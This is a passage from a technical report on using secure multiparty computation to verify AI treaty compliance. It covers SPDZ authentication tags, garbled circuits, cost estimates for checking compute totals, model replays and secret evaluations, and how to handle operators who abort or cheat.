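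An operator can sabotage this stage by introducing an error, so that the third number in a triple isn't the product of the other two. SPDZ catches this by using up a second triple. Suppose the second triple is 2, 4 and 8, and the operators jointly pick the random number 10 after both triples exist. They open 10×5 − 2 = 48 and 3 − 4 = −1. Then they compute, on shares,

10×15 − 8 − (−1)×2 − 48×4 − (−1)×48 = 0.

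If the first triple had been 5, 3 and 16, the result would have been 10, and the operators would have stopped. A bad triple passes only if the errors in the two triples cancel for the random number chosen, which the saboteur can't predict.

### Catching a lying operator

An operator can still cheat by lying about its shares during the computation. Suppose C had actually used 38 units, so the total was 106. With *r* at 600, the operators should open 706, and the verdict should be no because *r* does not lie between 606 and 706. But if C's operator sent a share that was 10 too low, the others would see 696 and test whether *r* lies between 596 and 696. It does, so the verdict would be a false yes. This would have the same effect as entering 28 units, but checking C's entry against its commitment would not catch it.

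Authentication tags prevent this. The operators hold shares of a random key α that none of them knows. For every secret *a*, they also hold shares of a tag:

tag(*a*) = α × *a*

The operators can add tags as they add secrets, since α×41 + α×27 = α×68, so the total and every other value they compute also have tags. Suppose α is 350. The tag of 706 is then 350 × 706, or 904 modulo 1009, and the tag of 696 would be 431. To hide its lie, C's operator would also have to lower its share of the tag by 350 × 10, which is 473 modulo 1009, but it doesn't know α, so it has to guess that amount.

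Checking a tag requires α, but once α is public anyone can forge tags. Damgård and colleagues therefore leave the check until the end. The operators open all the intermediate values without checking them. Then they agree on random multipliers *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, and each operator combines its tag shares with these multipliers and commits to the result. It also commits to its share of the verdict. Only then do they open α. Finally, they open the commitments and check that

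α × (*e*₁*v*₁ + *e*₂*v*₂ + …) = *e*₁tag(*v*₁) + *e*₂tag(*v*₂) + …

where *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the opened values. By the time a cheat knows the key, it can no longer change its answer. If the check passes, the operators open the verdict, which has its own tag, and check that too. If it fails, they stop, knowing that somebody cheated but not who. Later versions of the protocol check the tags without opening α, so the same key can serve for many verdicts.

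A cheat can escape detection by guessing α, or if the random multipliers happen to cancel out the errors. With a modulus of *p*, each has a chance of at most 1/*p*, so the chance of escape is at most 2/*p*. For *p* = 1009, that is about 1 in 500, which is too high for a treaty. With a 64-bit modulus, it is about 1 in 9 × 10¹⁸. To send fewer messages, the operators can generate all the multipliers as powers of one random number, but the chance of escape then grows with the number of opened values. With a million opened values and a 64-bit modulus, it is about 1 in 18 trillion.

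The example uses a prime modulus because simple tags are weak modulo a power of two, although computers handle powers of two more easily. Modulo 1024, an operator that changes its share by 512 has to change the tag by α × 512, which is 0 if α is even and 512 if α is odd, so it can guess the right change half the time. Sun and Makri list several protocols designed for powers of two, which use larger numbers for the tags to prevent this.

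The states' entries need tags too, but a state can't compute the tag of 41 without knowing α. The operators therefore prepare a tagged random number, say 900, and reveal the number to A alone. A publishes 41 − 900, which is 150 modulo 1009, and the operators add 150 to the shared 900. They now hold shares of 41 and its tag, and no one can learn anything about A's figure from the published 150.

### Which protocol suits which verdict

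SPDZ belongs to the dishonest-majority family of protocols, and the Shamir multiplication above belongs to the honest-majority family.

Honest-majority protocols avoid computationally heavy encryption, and they can catch some lies without tags. If the shares of 6 are 8, 10 and 12 and the third operator claims 15, the three points no longer lie on a line, so everyone knows that somebody lied. With a fourth operator, whose share is 14, the other three points still lie on a line, so everyone can tell who lied. Three operators still need a separate check for multiplication, because some parabola passes through any three points. *Optimized Honest-Majority MPC for Malicious Adversaries* works with three operators and improves cut-and-choose, in which the operators open a random sample of their triples to check them and then use the rest.

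If only two states share a cap, they can use a third technique, the garbled circuit, which grew out of Yao's work in the 1980s. Suppose A has used 41 units and B 27. B can subtract its figure from the cap of 100, so the two states only need to check whether 41 is at most 73, which is the millionaires' problem.

The states first write the comparison as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two binary digits and output one. For each wire in the circuit, A generates two random strings, called labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, A makes a table with four rows, one for each combination of inputs. Each row contains the correct output label, encrypted with that row's two input labels. A shuffles the rows and sends B all the tables, along with the labels for A's own digits. B gets the labels for its digits through oblivious transfer, so A doesn't learn B's digits.

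B now has one label for each input wire. At each gate, B's two labels decrypt only one row, which gives B the label for the next wire. B works through the whole circuit without learning whether any label stands for 0 or 1. At the end, A tells B which of the two possible final labels means yes.

This takes only a few rounds of messages, however deep the circuit is, which helps if the two computers are on different continents. But the basic method is safe only against semi-honest states. A could build a circuit that outputs the first digit of B's figure, and B couldn't tell, because every table looks random. One remedy is again cut-and-choose. A makes many garbled circuits, B has A open some to prove they are correct, and they use the rest. Other versions add tags to the tables.

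Addition is a weakness of garbled circuits. A circuit needs about one AND gate for each binary digit it adds, and each AND gate needs a table. Adding the 4,000 figures from the earlier hashing example would take about 252,000 tables, or roughly 8 megabytes with current methods. A modern link would carry that easily, but parties using secret sharing would add the figures locally and send nothing until the final comparison.

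| | Honest majority | Dishonest majority (SPDZ) | Garbled circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 3 or more | 2 or more | 2 in the basic version |
| Adding | No messages | No messages | One table per digit |
| Multiplying | One or more rounds per layer | One round per layer, plus a triple | One table per AND gate, no extra rounds |
| Work before the verdict | Little | Heavy | Moderate |
| Suits | Long lists and neutral operators | A few rivals | One comparison between two states |

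For the three states in the example, the dishonest-majority protocol fits best. A needs protection because B and C might collude, and the check uses so few multiplications (72) that the heavy preparation hardly matters. A treaty with seven operators, several of them neutral, and thousands of figures a quarter could use an honest-majority protocol, which would also still produce a verdict if one operator dropped out.

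Distance between the parties adds little delay to a comparison. The protocols that Wang and colleagues tabulate took 44 rounds in 2006, 15 in 2007 and 5 in 2009, and their own takes 2 with a dealer's help. Even 44 rounds would take only about four seconds at a tenth of a second each, which is negligible for a verdict that governments need four times a year. Rounds matter more when thousands of steps depend on one another, as in the SHA-256 check. For such cases, *More Efficient Constant-Round Multi-Party Computation from BMR and SHE* (Lindell, Smart and Soria-Vazquez, 2016) describes a protocol with very few rounds that works for more than two parties and tolerates a dishonest majority. Its complexity grows with the square of the number of parties, compared with the cube for an earlier design of the same kind.

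Wang and colleagues point out that some of the fastest comparison methods work only for two or three operators, so a treaty that expects to add members should avoid depending on them. *Rabbit* (Makri, Rotaru and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general method that tolerates a dishonest majority and works with a prime modulus or a power of two. Wang and colleagues treat it as the standard to improve on, and the public toolkit MP-SPDZ includes an implementation. The treaty's engineers could therefore build the comparison from published designs, though rivals would still want to write and check their own programs.

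## Checking training runs and models: what it costs

The check on the three states' total took 72 multiplications. A large training run takes around 10²⁵ operations, and a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) needs more than a hundred billion operations to produce one token. MPC can in principle handle all of these computations, so a treaty could ask the operators to do more than add up totals. They might rerun a recorded segment of training to see whether it gives the claimed result, or test a secret model on secret questions. A short formula gives a rough estimate of the resources needed before anybody writes code.

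### Rounds, bytes and local work

The time that a joint computation takes is roughly

time ≈ rounds × network delay + data sent ÷ bandwidth + local work.

Operators can buy more bandwidth and faster computers, but they can do little about network delay. Light in a glass fibre takes over 50 milliseconds to travel the 11,000 kilometres from Washington to Beijing, and real networks are slower, so 150 milliseconds per round of communication is a sensible allowance for operators on different continents.

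The check on the compute total takes one round to open the masked total, nine to compare binary digits and one to open the answer. The range checks can run at the same time, so they add no rounds. Eleven rounds at 150 milliseconds each take 1.65 seconds, and checking the authentication tags takes a few more rounds. Sending the data adds little time. *PriFFT* (2025), a system for adapting language models to private data, gives a formula for the traffic of one common comparison protocol, which comes to about 4.5 kilobytes for 64-bit numbers. Preparing 72 triples takes about a second at the 13 milliseconds each that Damgård and colleagues reported.

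Checking weight files against the approved-model list takes little more time or communication. Comparing two 256-bit hashes takes 255 AND operations in eight layers. If a state loaded 1,000 weight files in a quarter and the list has 100 entries, the check takes about 25 million ANDs in 25 layers. The operators wait less than four seconds and send about 10 megabytes.

Matching chip inventories takes longer. At the rate Reinhold and colleagues estimated for two states, matching China's estimated 1.12 million frontier chips would take at least five and a half days, which a treaty body could accept once a quarter.

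Repeating a whole training run on secret shares would require an impractical amount of communication. Suppose that half of the 10²⁵ operations are multiplications, and that three operators each send one 8-byte value per multiplication, close to the minimum for current protocols. They would send 1.2 × 10²⁶ bytes in total. A link of 1 terabit per second carries 1.25 × 10¹¹ bytes a second, so the transfer would take 9.6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 30 million years.

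That estimate is too high, because neural networks do most of their arithmetic as inner products, which multiply two lists of numbers pair by pair and add up the results. In the Shamir multiplication shown earlier, an operator could add all its local products before sending anything, then re-share only the sum. If every inner product has 4,096 terms, the traffic falls by a factor of 4,096 and the time falls to about 7,400 years.

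The 7,400 years excludes two steps that would each take substantial time: rounding the result of each inner product and computing the non-linear functions between a neural network's layers. Each operator would also have to repeat the arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which are several times longer than those AI chips handle fastest, so it would need a cluster at least as large as the one it was checking. No plausible improvement in communication networks would close a gap this large, so the rest of this section covers smaller computations.

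### Running a model on secret shares

Researchers have built many systems that run neural networks on secret data, mostly so that a customer can use a company's model without showing the company the question. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audits 62 of these systems, published between 2022 and July 2026. All of them run Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

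In 2022 the largest model that any of these systems had run had 340 million parameters. PUMA ran a 7-billion-parameter model in 2023 with three servers, and SIGMA ran a 13-billion-parameter model in 2024 with two. SIGMA's is still the record, while commercial models have passed a trillion parameters. A few later papers include larger models, but with compromises such as encrypting only part of a 70-billion-parameter model. Das and colleagues fitted cost curves to the published measurements and extended them to larger models. The table gives the cost of one generated token.

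| System | 7 to 13 billion parameters (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two servers and a dealer | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | 115 s, 58 GB, plus 1.4 TB of keys | 384 s, 188 GB, plus 4.9 TB of keys |
| PUMA: three servers | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee: two parties, with homomorphic encryption | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |

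An ordinary computer with AI chips produces a token from a 70-billion-parameter model in tens of milliseconds, so secure multiparty computation is between a thousand and a hundred thousand times slower. Protected chips have far less overhead, below 7% in benchmarks cited by *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

These figures are approximate. The same paper reports about 8 minutes per token for BumbleBee on a 7-billion-parameter model, while Das and colleagues report nearly 14. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for rented models, reports about 5 minutes for PUMA, but the 164 seconds in the table is the time for the second token, after the system has read the prompt. Out of 1,891 possible pairs of systems, Das and colleagues found only one whose published results could be compared directly, with the same kind of model, security and accounting.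 That pair exists only because one team had rebuilt the other's system.

The test network carried 20 gigabits per second, so sending PUMA's 2.1 gigabytes of data would have taken less than a second. Nearly all of the 164 seconds went on local work and waiting for messages, so a faster link would have made little difference.

SIGMA is faster because it uses function secret sharing. A dealer prepares pairs of keys in advance, one for each server. Each server can then use its key to evaluate a comparison on its own, so the servers send each other far less data. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, reports that traffic fell from 281 gigabytes in 2022 to 0.99 gigabytes with this technique. Both figures are for one run of BERT-base, an older language model with about 110 million parameters that classifies text rather than generating it.

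The fall is smaller than it looks, because the keys also have to be sent. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) re-measured SIGMA on BERT-base and found that the servers exchanged 1.06 gigabytes but used up 18 gigabytes of keys, each of which can be used only once. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Das and colleagues estimate that sending the keys for one token over a 9.4-gigabit network would take 20 minutes, while the computation itself would take about two.

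The dealer is also a worse problem for a treaty than for a company. As with triples, a dealer that colluded with one server could read the secrets. The states could replace the dealer by generating the keys jointly, but this would itself take a lot of resources.

Progress since SIGMA has been steady but modest. FuseFSS keeps SIGMA's approach but handles the non-linear functions with a shared method. It runs 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than SIGMA, with keys 20 to 24% smaller. Two servers, each with one graphics card, took 1.15 seconds to run BERT-base on 128 tokens of text. In these tests, the weights were public and only the text was secret.

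Distance would slow it down a great deal. Ma and colleagues project 3.4 seconds for the same task with a network delay of half a millisecond, and 9.9 seconds with less bandwidth and a delay of 4 milliseconds. By the cost formula, the difference implies about 1,500 rounds. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, operators would therefore spend nearly four minutes waiting, on a model thousands of times smaller than those a treaty would cover. This is a good reason to put the operators' machines in one building for anything beyond totals and lists, despite the security problems described earlier.

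More operators also mean more work. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the time small neural networks took to answer from under a second to several seconds, even with no network between the parties. Some protocols handle large groups better. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes a system, tested with 11 to 63 parties, that packs several secrets into each sharing. A treaty with five or seven operators would probably not need it.

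Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems that assume semi-honest parties. Das and colleagues count 55 such systems among the 62, and only four that resist malicious parties. Rival governments need the stronger protection, so the times in the table are lower bounds for a treaty.

### Training on secret shares

Training is harder than running a model, because each step runs the network forwards, works backwards through it to find how to change every weight, and then changes the weights. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) gives the best recent measurement, from fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a classifier with about 355 million parameters, on secret shares held by two semi-honest servers. With passages of 512 tokens and a local network of 3 gigabits per second, one ordinary training step took about 11 minutes and 970 gigabytes of traffic. A complete fine-tuning run on a small set of film reviews, with shorter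 passages, took 66 hours and 67 terabytes.

The figures for a single step are slightly inconsistent. Sending 970 gigabytes at 3 gigabits per second would take 43 minutes, but the reported total time for the step is 652 seconds. The 970 gigabytes therefore probably counts the same traffic at both ends and in both directions. The times listed for the parts of the step also add up to 791 seconds, not 652. An error of this size doesn't affect the conclusion.

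The backward pass and the weight update took most of the time, 73% of the total according to the developers. Their own method avoids both steps by having the servers only run the model forwards. The owner of the data then scores the results on its own computer and adjusts a short prefix attached to each input, leaving the model's weights unchanged. This cut the time from 66 hours to about 9. The method does not help with a treaty, because the operators would have to repeat the state's actual training, including the backward pass.

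### How far sampling helps

The operators don't have to check everything if they sample the committed records at random, as in the gateway design described earlier. Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false and the operators check *n* of them. The chance that every one they pick is honest is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, however large the archive is.

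| Share of records that are false | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of records to sample depends on how small a violation the negotiators think still matters. If a site does 10²⁶ FLOP of work a year, a state would have to falsify about 1% of the site's records to hide a 10²⁴ FLOP project there, and 300 samples would probably expose it. Detecting a 10²³ FLOP project would take about 3,000 samples.

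Sampling works poorly for some rules. In the inventory check, 200 missing chips among 1.12 million is one in 5,600, so finding one with 95% probability would take about 17,000 samples. Comparing the full lists is simpler and gives an exact count. Sampling also can't reliably find a violation that consists of a single event, such as one conversation in which a model explained how to make a nerve agent.

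Cankaya relies on random sampling because a state that wants to stay hidden must escape every check. That reasoning is safer for records than for operators, because a state gains from false records only if it keeps falsifying them, and its overall chance of being caught grows every quarter. If each quarter's checks had a 95% chance of catching a state that kept 1% of its records false, the state would have about one chance in 170,000 of going undetected for a year.

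He also expects the checkers to screen millions of pieces of work every day, even with sparse sampling, because he wants evidence on every use of a model. At SIGMA's projected 115 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model, a million checks a day would occupy more than 1,300 pairs of servers around the clock. MPC suits a quarterly sample of a few hundred much better than continuous monitoring. Lycklama and colleagues also consider it generally infeasible to keep a large MPC system with many parties running continuously, and their Arc system runs its audits as a separate phase on committed data.

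The operators have to make the random choice jointly, and only after the state has committed to its records.

### Replaying a piece of training

A replay reruns part of a recorded training run from the committed weights and data and compares the result with the committed one. Suppose a state splits a run of 10²⁵ FLOP into a million segments of 10¹⁹ FLOP, each roughly one training step of a very large model. With inner products of 4,096 terms, the operators would send 29 petabytes to replay one segment. This would take 2.7 days on the terabit link, and 300 segments would take a little over two years. These figures still exclude rounding and non-linear functions.

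If the time and communication measured in *SecP-Tuning* grew in proportion to the number of parameters, one step on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about a day and a half and require sending about 190 terabytes of data. That estimate assumes short inputs like those in the test, whereas real training steps process millions of tokens.

The state could reduce the operators' work by offering smaller segments. If each covered 10¹⁶ FLOP, about ten seconds of work for one H100 at its peak speed, the 300 replays would take less than a day by the same optimistic estimate. But the recording equipment would have more work, because a segment this small starts and ends in the middle of a step, so the state would have to commit to the numbers that passed between its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a pod, a tightly connected group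 of chips, exchanges 131 gigabytes of gradients a second during training. Over 90 days that is about an exabyte per pod, which the state would have to store or be able to regenerate exactly.

Outside MPC, an H100 running at peak speed would repeat a segment of 10¹⁹ FLOP in about three hours, and a hundred of them would finish all 300 segments in less than a day. The two sides would still have to agree on a place to run those chips.

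### Replaying a model's output

Operators might instead want to confirm that a recorded answer came from an approved model. Because they already have the answer as shares, they can run it through the model once with the prompt, rather than generate it again token by token. They then check the probability the model assigns to each token in the answer. A token with a very low probability suggests that a different model produced the answer.

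One pass of a 70-billion-parameter model over a short text would take about 115 seconds with SIGMA's method, so 300 replays would take about 10 hours. They would also use about 420 terabytes of keys, which would take four days to send over a 9.4-gigabit network or about an hour over a terabit link. The operators could shorten the computation by running several replays at once, since these would share communication rounds.

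This is expensive but possible, though that is a projection, since nobody has published a full run of this kind above 13 billion parameters. Much quicker methods exist if the records are secret from the rival but not from the party doing the checking. *Maverick* (2026), for example, lets an ordinary laptop verify the output of a 400-billion-parameter model running on somebody else's machine.

### Putting a secret exam to a secret model

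Secret evaluations are the strongest case for MPC among these checks, because the inspector's questions and the state's weights both have to stay secret.

The running time depends heavily on the form of the answers. Each multiple-choice question takes a single pass, since the model has to produce only one token. Checking the tokens against the secret answer key and counting the correct answers adds almost no time. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 300 questions, the projections in the table give about 10 hours for SIGMA's method, at least five and a half days for PUMA's and about a month for BumbleBee's. PUMA's figure is a minimum because it leaves out the time to read each question. With 300 questions, the score would be within about six percentage points of the model's true success rate 95% of the time. The operators would release only whether the score was above the agreed limit.

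A written answer takes one pass through the model per token. At 115 seconds per pass, a 500-token answer would take 16 hours, and 300 such answers would take 200 days. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and many of the most worrying abilities, such as breaking into a computer network, show up only in long tasks with tools. Operators can't test those abilities on secret shares at any realistic speed.

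A multiple-choice test also measures less, because it shows only whether a model can recognise a correct step. A state could still claim that its model can't put the steps together. An inspector limited to this kind of test would have to set the pass mark cautiously and accept that some harmless models would fail.

### Screening text

Screening means running a classifier over recorded text to see, for example, whether people are using a model for something the treaty forbids. The text is secret, but the two sides can agree on the classifier and make it public. FuseFSS was tested under this arrangement.

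*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a pod serving users receives at most about 85 kilobytes of tokens a second, some 1.5 million times less than the gradient traffic during training. At 18 bits per token, which is enough for a vocabulary of 200,000, that is about 38,000 tokens a second, or 295 passages of 128 tokens. FuseFSS takes 1.15 seconds to run BERT-base on one passage. At that rate, one pair of servers would need about 340 seconds to screen each second of a single pod's traffic.

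A sample is much more manageable. Three hundred passages would take about six minutes, with 270 gigabytes of traffic and 4 terabytes of keys.

A classifier designed for MPC could be far quicker. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes the winning entry in a competition to predict whether a secret drug will bind to a public protein. The model performs only simple operations on the secret drug and uses most of its capacity to process the public protein. Two servers with graphics cards needed less than 10 milliseconds per prediction. If a text classifier were equally quick, three pairs of servers could keep up with a whole pod.

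Text is harder, though, because all of it is secret and none of the work can be done on public data. A small public classifier is also easy to fool, since the state can study it and learn which phrasings get past it. The inspector could keep the classifier secret too, but then the operators would have to multiply two secrets at every step, which would require the servers to send more data.

### Two kinds of arithmetic

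Even with faster networks, an honest replay may not match the record, because AI chips and MPC protocols round numbers differently.

AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. A chip that kept three digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The answer depends on the order of the additions, which can vary from one run to the next when thousands of chips work in parallel.

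MPC protocols for neural networks mostly use whole numbers, so the operators represent a fraction as a count of small units. Real systems use units much finer than sixteenths, but with sixteenths, 1.3 becomes 21 and 2.6 becomes 42. Multiplying them gives 882 in units of 1/256, so the operators divide by 16 to get back to sixteenths. The result rounds to 55 sixteenths, or about 3.44, whereas the true product is 3.38.

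Dividing a shared number is awkward. In the earlier example, the shares of 41 were 312, 500 and 238 modulo 1009. If each operator divided its own share by 16 and dropped the remainder, they would get 19, 31 and 14, which add up to 64 instead of the correct answer, 2. This happens because the original shares add up to 1050, which is 1009 more than 41. The modulus normally removes that excess, but dividing by 16 shrinks it to about 63, which the modulus doesn't remove.

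Some corrections for this need little traffic, but the usual ones leave a result that may be off by one unit at random. An exact correction takes about as much traffic as a comparison. If the operators sent 4.5 kilobytes per inner product instead of the 24 bytes in the earlier estimate, a full training run would take about 1.4 million years rather than 7,400.

Softmax, a non-linear function that turns a list of scores into probabilities, needs exponentials and division. It took 75% of the running time in the *SecP-Tuning* measurement. Designers often replace non-linear functions with simpler ones that give nearly the same results. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, 40 approximate the original model, 14 change its structure, and only 7 compute it exactly.

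A replay in MPC therefore has to accept results close to the record. The gap can be tiny for a small, carefully designed model, as with the drug-prediction system, whose answers were within 0.02% of those from ordinary arithmetic. In a deep network, small errors can build up from layer to layer. In training they also build up from step to step, so each replayed segment has to start from committed weights.

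### What tolerance does to the verdict

If an honest segment exceeds the treaty's allowed gap one time in a thousand, a check of 300 samples has a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of raising at least one false alarm. With quarterly checks, an honest state would have about a 70% chance of failing at least once in a year.

The parties could let the state pass with up to two mismatches. That lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 0.4% per quarter. But if 1% of the records are false, the chance of catching the state also falls, from 95% to 58%. The operators would need about 630 samples to get back to 95%, which doubles the cost and raises the chance of a false alarm again, to nearly 3%.

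| Samples | Mismatches allowed | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching 1% false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 26% | 95% |
| 300 | 2 | 0.4% | 58% |
| 630 | 2 | 2.6% | 95% |

Alternatively, the parties could widen the gap they allow, but a wide gap makes cheating easier. If a state fine-tuned an approved model slightly, the altered model's outputs might stay within the gap, and the replay would count it as the approved one. The parties would have to find the right width by experiment, on models and chips like those the treaty covers, before signing.

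The difficulty is smaller for a replay on ordinary chips. Cankaya cites a system called Verde that controls the order of floating-point operations and gets bit-for-bit identical results on several kinds of Nvidia chip. If a state used such software, a replay on chips could be checked for an exact match. MPC could do the same only if it imitated floating-point arithmetic as a circuit, which takes hundreds or thousands of AND operations for each addition or multiplication, or if the state had run its model in whole-number arithmetic.

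The verdict function should at least distinguish two kinds of failure. If the data a state enters don't match its commitment, the state has changed something. If the data match but the replay falls outside the tolerance, the cause might be a false record, a faulty chip or chance differences in rounding. If the function output 0 in both cases, the other governments couldn't tell which had happened.

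### Which checks fit

The ratings below assume quarterly verdicts and, for the model checks, operators with good equipment in one building. The times for those checks come from semi-honest protocols.

| Check | Rough cost | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Compute totals | A few seconds, even between continents | Feasible |
| Chip inventories | 7 minutes for 1,000 entries, five or six days for 1.1 million | Feasible |
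| Approved-model lists | A few seconds for 1,000 files and 100 approved models | Feasible |
| Data screening | 6 minutes for 300 short passages; one pair of servers is 340 times too slow for all of a pod's traffic | Feasible on samples |
| Segment replay: model outputs | 10 hours and 420 TB of keys for 300 short texts at 70 billion parameters (projected) | Feasible on samples, with a tolerance |
| Segment replay: training | More than two years for 300 segments, before rounding and non-linear functions | Out of reach |
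| Secret evaluations: multiple choice | 10 hours to a month for 300 questions at 70 billion parameters (projected) | Feasible on samples |
| Secret evaluations: written answers and long tasks | 200 days or more for 300 answers of 500 tokens | Out of reach |

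## Handling refusals, cheating and disputed verdicts

A joint computation can fail in four ways. An operator may stop before there is a result, stop after seeing the result, send wrong numbers, or deny the verdict later. The treaty has to set the consequences of each in advance, because after a failure the parties will disagree about who caused it.

An operator that quits before the operators open the result does the least damage, because until then each holds only random-looking shares. It has learned nothing from the check on the three states' total, and the others can start again with fresh random numbers. No protocol can force a state to enter its figure, but the operators can replace a missing figure with an agreed default. A treaty could set this default at the highest permitted entry, which was 336 units in the earlier example. The total would then exceed the cap of 100, so a state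 could not hide a total above the cap by refusing. The record should name the state that withheld its figure, since the other two may have kept to their share.

### The last message

The three operators finish that check by publishing their shares of the answer. If A and B publish first, C can combine their shares with its own, learn the verdict and then refuse to publish its share. If the operators commit to their shares beforehand, C can't change its share, but it can still refuse to reveal it.

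Releasing the answer gradually over many rounds does not fully solve this. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) studies two computers that toss a coin by exchanging messages, so that both should end up with the same random bit. At every point, each computer has a fallback, the bit it would output if the other stopped sending messages. The two fallbacks are independent at the start, so they match only by chance, but they must match by the end. At some point in between, one computer's fallback must therefore reflect information that the other's does not yet reflect.

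A cheating computer can exploit that point by working out its own latest fallback before it sends its next message. If it likes the bit, it sends the message, lets the other computer catch up and then quits. If it dislikes the bit, it quits at once and leaves the other with an older fallback. For a protocol with *r* rounds, Cleve lists 4*r* + 1 quitting strategies like this and shows that at least one of them shifts the odds by

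ε / (4*r* + 1),

where ε is the amount by which the computers' chance of agreeing exceeds one half. If they always agree, ε is ½. Some cheat can then shift the odds by at least 1.1 percentage points in an 11-round protocol and 0.0125 points in a 1,000-round one. Extra rounds can shrink the advantage but never remove it.

Cleve extends the result to larger groups in which half the computers may cheat. *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, by Chung, Guo and colleagues, notes that a cheating majority doesn't have to send false messages, because stopping early is enough.

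A protocol is completely fair if either everyone gets the result or nobody does. No method can guarantee this for every function unless most of the operators are honest. If two parties could compute every function fairly, each could enter a secret random bit, and the exclusive-or of the two bits would be a perfectly unbiased coin toss. Cleve showed that such a coin toss is impossible.

When two rivals compute alone, one may learn the verdict and withhold it. With a garbled circuit, B reads the answer and is supposed to report it to A, but B can choose not to reply. B learns no more about A's figure than it would from an honest run, but it can decide, after seeing the verdict, whether the verdict becomes official. If B goes silent only after a "no", its silence reveals the answer, so to hide the answer, B would also have to spoil some runs that ended in "yes".

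Comparing two small numbers is an exception to the general rule. In 2008 Dov Gordon, Carmit Hazay, Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell showed that two parties can solve the millionaires' problem with complete fairness if the possible amounts cover a small range. Suppose A has used 41 units and B's figure leaves room for 73, so the verdict is yes. An ordinary joint computation first hides the answer among 100 rounds of messages. A can read it only in round 41 and B only in round 73, and neither knows the other's round. If A reads the answer and quits, B doesn't have it yet, so B assumes that A's figure is 41 and correctly concludes yes because 41 is below 73. If A had used 80 units, B would read the "no" first, and if B quit, the same reasoning would lead A to the right answer.

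At 150 milliseconds a round, 100 rounds take 15 seconds, but a range of 100,000 units would take over four hours. The method also doesn't produce an official verdict when a party quits. If A had used 80 units and quit in round 10, B would wrongly conclude that the answer was yes, so the treaty would still need a rule about quitting.

### Making refusal pointless

Adding neutral operators to form an honest majority avoids the problem, since the honest operators can always finish the computation and nobody gains by withholding the last message. But, as before, a majority could collude to read the secrets.

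The basic tag check in SPDZ shows that somebody cheated but not who. Rivals who need to know can use a protocol with identifiable abort, in which a cheat can still prevent a verdict but everybody learns who did it. Arc, the auditing system that Lycklama and colleagues built, needs to identify the cheat because a party that fears an audit has a strong incentive to disrupt it unnoticed. Arc therefore gives every party except the clients a public key for signing, and uses a broadcast channel for the audit.

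The broadcast channel matters most when an operator goes silent. If A says it sent a message and B says nothing arrived, nobody else can tell who is lying. If both have to post their messages to a public board by a deadline, everyone can see which one is missing.

*Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol that identifies cheating operators and still guarantees a result. Operators post commitments to their shares on a public board, where outsiders can check each operator's work even if every operator is corrupt. The protocol uses Shamir secret sharing, so the computation can finish if a few operators drop out. With seven operators, the treaty parties could let any five complete the computation. Two operators could then refuse without stopping the verdict, and four colluding operators would still learn nothing from their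 shares.

Rivinius and colleagues tested their protocol on a small neural network with 118,272 multiplications. The stage that uses the secrets took 20 times as long as in plain SPDZ with no network delay, and 11 times as long with a delay of 100 milliseconds. Each operator sent 1,240 bits per multiplication, compared with 256 in plain SPDZ. These figures assume that the operators run 32,768 copies of the calculation at once. If each of the 72 multiplications in the three-state check filled a batch of that size by itself, an operator would send less than 400 megabytes, which is manageable once a quarter.

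A treaty can also penalize refusal, which needs no new cryptography beyond a way to see who refused. The penalty has to equal the one for a "no". If a "no" did a state 40 points of political damage and a refusal only 15, a state that read a "no" before the others would always refuse. But a power cut can look like a refusal, and a rival could make a state appear to refuse by damaging a cable. The simplest solution is for a refusal and a "no" to trigger the same kind of investigation, which can clear an innocent state. A grace period of a few days and a second route for messages, such as a courier, would keep most accidents from leading to an investigation.

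### What failed runs give away

Even a run that produces no verdict can reveal a secret. In a garbled circuit, B gets the labels for its digits from A by oblivious transfer, and A can supply a valid label for 0 and an invalid one for 1. The run then fails only if B's digit is 1, so A learns the digit from whether B complains. Designers counter this by splitting each digit into several random pieces, so that a bad label can expose only a random piece.

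Limiting the number of attempts also limits how much a rival can learn by sabotaging runs. Suppose a treaty allows three attempts a quarter and stops at the first verdict. A quarter can then end in seven ways, with a yes or a no on any of the three attempts, or with three failures. If the secret is a whole number between 0 and 1,023, even a rival that planned its sabotage perfectly could be sure only of narrowing it to 147 possible values, compared with 512 from a single honest run. A lucky rival could narrow it somewhat further, so the operators should count failed runs as well as successful ones against the query budget, and exclude any operator they catch causing a failure.

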